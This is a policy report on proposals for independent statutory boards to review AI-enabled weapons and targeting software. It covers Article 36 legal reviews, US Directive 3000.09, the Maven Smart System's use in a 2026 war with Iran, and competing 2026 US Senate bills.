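# Statutory review boards for AI weapons: design options, precedents and parliamentary oversight

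## What an AI weapons review board is meant to do

An AI weapons review board is a proposed public body that would examine weapons and targeting software that use artificial intelligence, before armed forces field them and again after operations. A statute would create the board, which would sit outside the military chain of command and employ its own technical staff. Most boards of exactly this kind are still proposals. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, discusses one that the law professor Ashley Deeks has suggested for the United States. This expert board would be within the executive branch but independent, and would have access to classified information.

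Defence ministries already check new weapons, partly because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges member states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful. A review board would add people who do not answer to the ministry and who know how to test an AI model.

### Weapons that select targets and software that proposes them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US Department of Defense adopted nearly the same wording in 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a radar to attack. An operator launches it, but nobody approves the particular radar it hits. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told the House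 of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that such weapons rely on the assumption that a radar belongs to an air-defence battery, when it could be on a hospital roof (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

An AI decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets for people who then decide on the use of force. The best-known case is the US military's Maven Smart System, supplied by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how it is typically used. Maven first gathers drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models then find possible targets in the live video and mark each with a yellow box. The user picks one, and the software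 compares the aircraft or other units that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effect. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let analysts question the system in ordinary English.

For a reviewer, the two systems differ in when a person can last catch an error. With the Harpy, the last human decision comes at launch, so a review has to establish beforehand how the weapon will behave everywhere it might search. With Maven, a person decides whether to accept each proposal before a strike, so a wrong proposal does harm only if that person accepts it. Testing Maven's software is therefore not enough, and the reviewer also needs to know how long operators spend on each proposal, what other evidence they have, and how often they say no. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral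 of the research institute Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people come to rely on the machine's output.

The line between the two is not always firm. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy restrict them to a semi-autonomous role, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping the label as the test. It would instead apply closer oversight wherever a system depends on machine learning that both carries risks such as misidentifying targets and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force. These criteria cover Maven but not the old Harpy, whose tracking is simple and predictable. A statute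 that mentioned only autonomous weapons would do the reverse. Because a great deal of military software gives advice of some kind, a board with the wider scope would need a threshold to keep its workload manageable.

### What a board would need to see

Model documentation is the record of how developers trained, tested and changed a model, including its known limits and failures. It can include results like those from early tests of Maven. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the system identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its accuracy dropped to 30 percent in snowfall. The snow figure is arguably more useful, because a commander can use it to judge when to distrust the software. Maven has by all accounts improved a great deal since, so the old scores are no guide to the current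 version, and a board would want results for each version. It would also want to know where the tests took place. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers trained it on many landscapes but validated it only in temperate Europe. It may still fail in the tropics, and the failure may be hard to detect.

Deployment parameters are the limits a force sets on a system in use: target types, area, time, the operator's role and confidence thresholds (how sure the software must be before it flags an object). The same technology can be acceptable under one set of limits and unacceptable under another. Richard Moyes, who runs the British campaign group Article 36, made this point to the Lords committee. He accepted missile-defence systems that watch an area of sky and respond to radar signatures matching a programmed profile. He worried more about the HAROP, a loitering munition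 that can search an area for a long time. The user loses the ability to predict what the weapon will hit as the search area grows, the search lasts longer and the target profile becomes more complex.

Reviewing an operation depends mainly on post-operation data: logs, sensor recordings, records of operator actions and damage assessments. A reviewer can use this data to compare what the system did with the predictions from testing, and to see whether operators really weighed its proposals. Without this data, a reviewer cannot establish whether software had any part in a disaster. Klare called its role unclear in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

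### A review that the ministry cannot cancel

A defence ministry that promises careful review only in its own policy can later rewrite that policy. The main American rules on autonomy in weapons are departmental policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, took effect with the approval of the deputy secretary of defense and cancelled the 2012 version. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update it again. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the new text would guard against friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego (2026) warned that any update that disrupted rigorous reviews would put American troops, allies and civilians at risk. But the revision needed no vote in Congress. If a statute required the reviews, the department would have to persuade Congress to amend it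 before dropping them.

Rules that are easy to change have some merit. The memorandum also calls for the directive to be re-examined every year, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says this is to keep pace with fast-changing AI systems. Test methods written into law would probably be out of date before the first review ended. The statute should therefore establish the board, its powers and the duty to submit systems to it, and let the board set and revise the technical methods.

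### Secret operations and unreadable models

Legislators and courts cannot easily see classified operations, and most could not assess an AI model even if they could. Deeks calls this combination a "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes a Congress with few staff and limited expertise, and courts that largely defer to the executive on national security.

Even basic facts are secret. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The military's inventories of its AI systems are also secret, although unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects as of 2023, according to Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026). Patel, summarising Deeks's book, writes that legislators may not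 know why an AI weapon failed, how much autonomy it had or what part it played in collateral damage. They may not even know which incidents deserve an inquiry. In Britain, the Lords committee also said that Parliament's capacity for oversight depends on the availability of information, Computer Weekly reported.

Access to classified files would not be enough for legislators to oversee AI weapons. Even the programmers of an AI system generally cannot follow the internal process that led to a given output, and Patel doubts whether members of Congress and their staffs have the expertise to evaluate technical information about such systems. Legislators also cannot simply rely on the defence ministry's understanding. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that militaries around the world have voiced concern about their own shortage of AI expertise, and Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself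 can get the data it needs from companies that treat their systems as proprietary. A committee with security clearance may therefore be unable to judge the material it sees, and university laboratories with the expertise to judge it will never get access. The case for a board rests on combining clearance and technical skill in one body.

One alternative is to require the executive to notify Congress, as it must for covert action. Deeks favours such reporting duties alongside an expert board. Patel objects that notification suits separate, identifiable events, whereas battlefield software may run continuously, so somebody must first decide which of its many outputs count as events. That is a fair argument for a standing body that can examine the system itself. A board would not make Congress more interested in oversight, though, and Deeks allows that Congress may have little interest in it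 while both parties see AI as the key to competition with China.

### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

The question became pressing on 28 February 2026, when the United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that Maven had enabled the American military to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in 96 hours. This is the most widely repeated figure about AI in that war. The quotation appears in *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report on Space War.

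The Justice Department filed the declaration on 15 June 2026 in a lawsuit that the civil rights organisation NAACP had brought against Elon Musk's company xAI over air pollution from the gas turbines that power its data centres. The government wanted the case dismissed because xAI's model, Grok, runs inside Maven. Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, places the 96 hours in the first four days of combat, which the quoted sentence does not specify, and notes that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok. The Debrief wrote that Grok had fired the missiles, but the quoted declaration describes decision support and contains nothing to support that claim. Stanley was also arguing that holding xAI back would do the military unacceptable harm, which is a reason to be cautious about his praise of Grok, though less so about a count he gave under oath.

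Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before Maven, and Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS also quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps using Maven needed roughly 20 people to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000.

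These averages do not show how long anyone looked at a given target, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war. Officers supposedly review every target before a strike, and CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour. That may be right, but the published figures cover only targets, hours and staff, and do not include an error rate.

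Even the identity of the model is uncertain. Stanley credited Grok. CSIS reported after the war had begun that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language functions up to then. According to AFP, the government acknowledged in March that Claude was still in use for the war, even though it had broken with Anthropic over a contract dispute. Both models may have played some part. A board with the version records could quickly find out which were used. The public has had to rely on the turbine case, which produced another disclosure in October, when xAI told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) notes that the company did not name the conflict.

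### Five tests of independence

A board that depended on the ministry would add little to the reviews the ministry already runs. But independence is a matter of degree, and a body can be independent in only some respects. Five tests can be used to compare how independent different bodies are.

| Test | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Can anyone other than the minister responsible for the weapons choose the members? |
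| Budget | Does the board have money and staff that the ministry cannot cut? |
| Access | Can the board demand classified and company-held material, or must it ask and hope? |
| Power to publish | Can the board release its findings, with secrets removed, without the ministry's consent? |
| Protection from dismissal | Do members serve fixed terms, with removal only for causes that the law names? |

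Existing overseers fall short on several of these. Chief AI officers at American agencies must both promote AI and make sure it is well tested, so the person checking a system may also have championed it. Patel writes that privacy and civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need. She wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels because the administration has been cutting oversight personnel. Toh and Ayoub describe similar cuts at the Pentagon, which has sharply reduced its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk of civilian harm.

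Britain's Ministry of Defence has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel to give it independent advice. Drone Wars' *Proceed with caution* (2023) reported that the Lords committee asked for the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes to be published. Outsiders could hardly judge how independent the advice was without knowing who gave it.

The rules on dismissal affect all of a board's other protections. Even if a board had outside members, a secure budget, full access and a legal right to publish, its members would still hesitate to publish an embarrassing report if the minister could dismiss them at will.

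## Weapons reviews that defence ministries already carry out

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the more than 170 countries that have joined the protocol must determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Each state chooses who carries out the review and how. In 2006, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the Geneva Conventions, published a guide to help states set up a review procedure.

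The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974 and has had an additional policy review for autonomous weapons since 2012.

### How an Article 36 review works

The duty applies to the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon, so a ministry should start its legal review while the design is still easy to change. "New" means new to the state. A country that buys a thirty-year-old missile second-hand must review it rather than adopt the seller's conclusion, because the two countries may have signed different treaties. Under the ICRC's guide, a significant modification to an old weapon also calls for a review.

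The reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary rule bans the weapon outright, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If there is no ban, the reviewer asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that its users cannot aim it at a specific military target or cannot limit its effects. The reviewer also asks whether it causes unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries beyond what its military purpose can justify. The protocol also prohibits weapons that would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

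One public example is the 1990 review by the US Army lawyer W. Hays Parks of a sniper bullet with a small opening at its tip. International law forbids bullets that expand easily in the body, and many bullets with open tips do. Parks examined why the bullet had the opening and what wounds it caused. He concluded that the opening improved accuracy and that the bullet did not expand in the prohibited way, so snipers could use it.

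The Harpy, the loitering munition that searches for radars, would raise different problems. A reviewer would find no treaty that bans it and nothing unusual about the injuries from its explosive charge, but would have to decide whether it can be aimed at a military target if it cannot tell an air-defence radar from another radar with a similar signal. That depends on where a force launches it and how far it may search. The reviewer could approve it on condition that commanders use it only in areas where they have good reason to think all such radars are military. Reviewers can also approve a weapon without conditions, ask for design changes, or find it unlawful.

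Governments have no duty to publish the results of their weapons reviews, and they rarely do. Britain and Australia have published descriptions of their procedures, but generally not the reviews themselves.

Most parties to the protocol may not have a regular review procedure. In the 2010s, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted between a dozen and twenty states that did. The real number could be higher, since a state can review weapons without telling anyone. Even twice that number would be a small minority of the states bound by Article 36.

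### Lawyers, committees and one government delegation

Sweden's arrangement comes closest to a review board. Its Delegation for International Humanitarian Law Monitoring of Arms Projects dates from 1974, before Article 36 existed. The government appoints the delegation, which includes legal, military, medical and technical experts. Defence agencies must notify it of their weapons projects. If a project does not comply with the law, the delegation can urge the agency to change the design, consider an alternative or restrict how the armed forces use the weapon.

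The delegation still falls short of the board that reformers want. It is based on a government ordinance, which ministers can amend without a vote in parliament, and its task is legal review, which need not include conducting its own tests of a weapon's software.

Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway also use committees, though these sit within the defence establishment and advise its leaders. Belgium's includes a military doctor alongside lawyers and officers, and the Dutch and Norwegian committees combine legal advice with military and technical knowledge. A doctor can help judge whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering by predicting its effects on the body. For an AI weapon, the more important question is usually whether it will hit the right target, which requires a specialist in machine learning. None of these committees was set up with that need in mind.

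Britain and Australia rely on lawyers inside defence to review weapons. Britain uses military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's think tank, and Australia uses its defence department's legal service. These lawyers can ask engineers and doctors for evidence, but no outside members join them in reaching a conclusion. They hold security clearances, know the projects and can raise problems early, but they work for the ministry that wants the weapons they judge.

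Article 36 has no separate test for human control, so a reviewer who wants to apply one has to find a standard in national policy. *The Standard We Have Not Yet Chosen*, published on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement, and Australia was not among them. These phrases are so loose that two competent reviewers could easily disagree about the same weapon.

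### Two approvals under Directive 3000.09

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a policy review in which senior officials consider whether an autonomous weapon system is legal, whether it works reliably and whether people can control it. Three of them must approve the system before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sign before development and again before fielding. The third signatory is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

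Before development, the officials can assess only a design and plans. They must verify that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will stop an attack, or prompt an operator for input, if it cannot complete the attack within the intended time and area. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary legal review by this point.

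Before fielding, the officials need evidence from tests under realistic conditions. Operators must have adequate training and a display they can easily understand, and the lawyers must have finished their review. The developers must have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, incoming data or use that could make it fail. "Fielding" includes sending a prototype into operational use, so a service cannot avoid the second approval by calling a weapon experimental.

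Many weapons never reach these officials, because the directive exempts four groups from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment
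- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on a single instruction. An operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but a model of tank is too general to count as a selected group. A drone that pursues one column is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same drone is autonomous and needs approval if it searches an area for any tank of a given model.

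The exemption for defensive weapons reflects long experience with systems that shoot down missiles, where a human decision on each shot might come too late. These weapons can still kill the wrong people, because firing only at equipment offers little protection to the people inside it. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery, an air-defence system of broadly this type, shot down a British Tornado jet after its software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, killing both crew members.

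The military service behind a weapon seems to have considerable influence over whether it is exempt. Pentagon guidance must require a written record of the decision, and a service may ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice. The group also supports the senior officials during a review. Its members represent offices such as policy, research, testing, legal affairs and the Joint Staff, and all must be government employees or serving military personnel. The group therefore has more technical knowledge than a panel of lawyers would, but it has no outside members and no seat reserved for a doctor.

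In 2019, seven years after the directive first took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo the senior review, Breaking Defense reported. The services may not have been developing such weapons, or the exemptions may have covered everything they wanted to build. Later use of the review is hard to judge because of the secrecy that DefenseScoop reported.

The 2023 revision added the working group and a flowchart but did not make the rules much stricter. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed it for clarifying the 2012 policy without substantially changing it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) also found the basic structure intact but called this a missed opportunity, objecting that key terms remained ambiguous and that the Pentagon could still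 waive the senior review.

### The waiver and the 2026 rewrite

In a case of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review and its checklist. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit. On paper, the separate duties to test the weapon and conduct a legal review still apply. But the weapon skips the only step at which several senior officials must consider the law, the test results and the operators' training together, and at which any one of them can refuse to sign.

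Congress has used the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, to make the department tell the congressional defence committees more about waivers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) trace the changes in *The NDAA*. The 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. Under the 2025 act, the department must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, including those with waivers. The 2026 act also requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department still does not have to send a new notice if it extends a waiver beyond the duration it first gave.

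None of these laws requires the Pentagon to keep the review, so the rewrite that the president ordered in June 2026 could weaken or drop it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the rewrite aims that could conflict. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also requires reliable, controllable AI systems and rigorous testing to ensure that they are so. An official could cite the memorandum to shorten or to strengthen the senior review. The 90-day deadline for the rewrite passed on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

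People disagree about whether the directive still requires human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently" removed the requirement. That conclusion looks premature, because Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, still describes the requirement as part of the directive. However, Liang also reads the memo as a sign that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

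The Pentagon's own account errs in the opposite direction by overstating human control. A department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That phrase usually means that a person approves each attack, but the directive includes a process for approving weapons that attack without that step. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, more accurately says that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own.

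### When the software changes after approval

A legal review works best when the weapon doesn't change afterwards. The sniper bullet that Parks approved in 1990 would behave the same way ten years later. An AI model may be different within weeks because its developers have retrained it on new images, adjusted its confidence threshold or replaced it. Even an unmodified model can become less accurate if the enemy changes its camouflage or the fighting moves from desert to city.

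Directive 3000.09 requires another review when a new version of an approved weapon differs "substantially" in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely countermeasures. If the difference takes the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval, it needs both senior approvals again. Smaller changes still require testing to confirm that critical safety features have not deteriorated. The directive is much more specific about such changes than Article 36, which does not mention software.

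The directive's weak point is that it gives no measure of "substantially". If an enemy starts covering its launchers with netting and engineers retrain a drone's recognition model to find them again, the algorithm and the countermeasures have changed, but the mission and the intended targets have not. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether this is routine maintenance or a new weapon.

Deciding which updates need fresh approval is harder because some corrections are urgent. The directive requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If every correction went back to three senior officials, troops might have to keep using a faulty version while they waited. But without any further review, a series of small updates could add up to a weapon that nobody had approved. A workable rule for sending updates back would probably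 need measurable triggers, such as a new class of target or a set fall in accuracy, and somebody other than the developer to check whether an update had met them.

### Whether targeting software counts as a weapon

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software like Maven carries no explosives, and a separate aircraft or missile conducts the strike. On a narrow reading, the directive therefore does not cover the software.

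The directive could be read more broadly, because it defines semi-autonomous weapons to include systems that cue targets to operators or help rank them. If Maven and the missile formed one weapon system, the directive's general rules on design and testing would also apply to the software. The senior review would still not apply, since semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it as long as an operator selects the targets.

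In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS argue that the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, so software that selects targets and directs an attack already fits the definition. They think officials are wrong to look only at the drone or missile. They want the rewritten directive to state explicitly that an autonomous weapon can be "running as the software that commands one".

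Bondar and Mande's argument is persuasive for software that can order a strike by itself. It is less persuasive for the decision-support systems that armed forces use today, because their proposed definition keeps the condition that the system can engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and Maven's users approve each strike. Bondar and Mande expect such software to act without an operator soon, and write that the directive would then cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That category is much wider than their definition, and the directive would need different wording to cover it.

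Others see less need for change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, in Just Security, recommends tightening the existing definitions, partly because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Clearer terms would help reviewers classify weapons correctly, but would not by themselves bring software that only gives advice under review.

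In practice the narrow reading seems to prevail. A House draft of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to AI that supports planning and target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called that a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, which suggests that the Pentagon does not already review such software under the directive. Clark thinks the gap matters because conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another's work as they go. When software does part of the planning, some of those checks disappear, and it is almost impossible to find out how the system reached its answer.

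Article 36 is broader, because it covers any new "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has argued that states should use it to review AI decision-support systems. The case is strong where software changes how a force chooses targets, since that is a natural meaning of "method". But the usual review questions are hard to apply to software. It does not itself wound anyone, so there is little to ask about unnecessary suffering. A lawyer with only a technical description of the software also could not say whether its use would lead to indiscriminate attacks, since that depends partly on the operators.

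American law now provides another route to review, which does not depend on whether a system counts as a weapon. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to create a common framework for assessing its AI models, whatever their purpose, and to assess all its major AI systems by January 2028. Maven would presumably qualify, but Basumallik and colleagues note that systems with fewer than 500 users a year do not count as major. A highly capable targeting tool used by a small specialised unit could therefore go unassessed. The team in charge of the framework is made up of the department's own technology leaders, and the act sets no minimum level of performance for the models.

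## Attempts to write AI weapons review into law

In the first half of June 2026, US senators introduced four bills that would legally require a review of AI weapons. All four assign the review to Defense Department officials. Proposals for a body outside the department have come mainly from scholars and advocates. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has pressed for better scrutiny without asking for a new statutory board.

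### The contract dispute with Anthropic

In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to add the words "any lawful use" to the department's AI contracts within 180 days. A company that accepted the clause could not set its own limits on how the military used its model. The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board that could waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so in principle the board could waive the reviews it requires.

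Anthropic, whose model Claude was already in military use, rejected the new terms. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the company was willing to let Claude help the United States fight wars, but not carry out mass surveillance of Americans or kill without human involvement. In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*). Anthropic still refused, lost a $200 million contract, and was labelled a security risk by the department. It sued, and a federal judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had retaliated against it.

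Much of this quarrel was about surveillance and free speech, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also made the technical argument that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that the law and the department's own policies already restricted such weapons, and that a supplier should not decide what the military may do. They had a point, since Anthropic is unelected and the department can always replace a cautious supplier with a less cautious one. But no outside body was responsible for testing Amodei's claim about reliability.

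The war with Iran began two days after Grantham-Philips's article appeared, so Congress took up the subject while the military was using AI to find targets. By June the Senate Armed Services Committee was looking to regulate this area for the first time, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

### Who would approve a weapon

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, would keep the approvals in Directive 3000.09 almost unchanged. The same senior officials would jointly verify a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The main difference is that the department could no longer drop the review by rewriting the directive. The bill also leaves out the directive's waiver for urgent military need.

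Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require only one official to determine in writing that a system met the bill's requirements. The defense secretary would choose the official, who could not rank below an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The secretary could therefore pick the eligible official least likely to object, whereas the directive allows any one of three officials to block a weapon that the other two support.

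The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, or RAIDA Act, is a bill from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the leading Democrats on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee and its Armed Services Committee respectively. It would make the under secretary for research and engineering the reviewer, who would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding but would not need his agreement. The choice is awkward because the under secretary is also the department's chief technology officer, responsible for getting new technology to the forces. Emil Michael, who held the post in early 2026, led the Pentagon's side of the talks with Anthropic. The bill would also make it department policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, though with rigorous human oversight.

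Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon able to select and attack targets unsupervised without certification from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon office that oversees realistic weapons trials. Of the reviewers in these bills, the director comes closest to the independence of a review board, because the test office does not develop or buy weapons and the Senate must confirm its head. But the director works for the defense secretary, and the president can remove him. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while Congress is considering giving it more work.

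Two further bills focus on how the military uses AI weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would limit autonomous killing without human authorisation and includes a test of error rates. In July, Representative Don Beyer introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026 with fellow Democrat Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett. The bill would require the department to identify who is responsible for each use of force involving AI. Commanders or operators would also, for five years, have to check every target against a second source.

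Beyer's target check addresses the worry that people approve whatever the software proposes, but a second AI product might satisfy it, because it accepts "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". The check is also hard to apply to a weapon like the Harpy, since an operator cannot verify a radar that the weapon has not yet found. Read strictly, the bill would rule out such weapons for five years, although its sponsors present it as a rule about command responsibility.

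| Bill | Who reviews | When | Does it cover targeting software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Three senior officials jointly | Before development and before fielding | Not in the advance review |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | One senior official chosen by the secretary | Before operational deployment | Yes, explicitly |
| RAIDA Act (Coons and Reed) | Under secretary for research and engineering | Before prototyping or development, and before fielding | Unclear |
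| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Before fielding | Only in general design rules |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Beyer) | No reviewer; commanders or operators check targets | During use | Probably, as an "artificial intelligence-enabled system" |

None of these five bills would create a body outside the Defense Department. The RAIDA Act's working group would support the officials who conduct the review. Kelly's bill would create an office within the Office of the Secretary of Defense to reduce civilian harm, and the secretary would designate its head.

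### Which systems would need approval

Gillibrand's bill is the only one that clearly requires senior approval for software like Maven. Its list of "high-consequence" applications includes AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations, so a reviewer would not have to decide whether the software and the missile together formed a weapon.

The general design rules in Schiff's HALO Act cover semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to recommend or rank targets, and the bill defines these to include systems that cue targets to an operator. But like the directive, the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the advance review. It also excludes systems that are not weapons and systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets. A lawyer could cite several of these clauses to argue that Maven is exempt from the review.

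The RAIDA Act is harder to interpret. It requires review of any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as any autonomous weapon, which seems broad enough to cover Maven. But its exceptions include "systems that are not weapon systems". That exception may be meant to apply only to the rules for weapons. If not, it would exempt much of the software that the rest of the bill seems to cover.

Kelly's certification would apply only to weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. A drone that chooses its own target while an operator watches would probably not need it, even if the operator had only seconds to intervene.

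Gillibrand's bill would ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions that the defense secretary may use only after certifying that a system meets six conditions. An autonomous weapon outside the exceptions would need approval from Congress. One exception covers semi-autonomous weapons, although the ban does not apply to them. Taken literally, the bill would therefore require certification for the many kinds of ordinary "fire and forget" missiles the armed forces own, which home in on a target the operator has selected.

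Schiff's HALO Act would sensibly tighten the directive's exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles. It would bring such a weapon back into the review if its engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The officials would then have to certify that the weapon could distinguish military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. However, a separate clause exempts systems used only against incoming missiles, rockets and shells when there is no time for a person to authorise each shot and no foreseeable risk of death or serious injury.

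Coons and Reed's bill would also let the secretary exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors. The secretary would first have to review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, and any of the congressional defence committees could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. The comparison is reasonable, since a well-tested autonomous weapon could make fewer mistakes than a tired crew. But the exemption would also cover the bill's later reviews, so the finding could remain in force after the weapon's software had changed.

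### What the reviewer would have to establish

The HALO and RAIDA Acts take much of their checklist from Directive 3000.09, including the limits on time and area, the legal review and the realistic tests. The bills differ more in what they require people to be able to do.

Schiff's bill replaces "appropriate levels of human judgment" with a firmer standard, under which a designated commander must "exercise ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. This makes it easy to identify who is accountable, but the officer could be far from the fighting and responsible for hundreds of attacks. A reviewer would have to decide whether someone in that position can control each one.

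The RAIDA Act keeps the directive's phrase and divides systems into two "levels of human judgment", but it defines those levels by risk. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. The bill does not tie either level to a particular amount of human control, and both go through the same review. For AI capabilities that are not weapons, Level 2 depends on the use of private data or on how badly a failure would affect the mission. Software that proposed the wrong building as a target could fall into Level 1 if the wider mission still succeeded.

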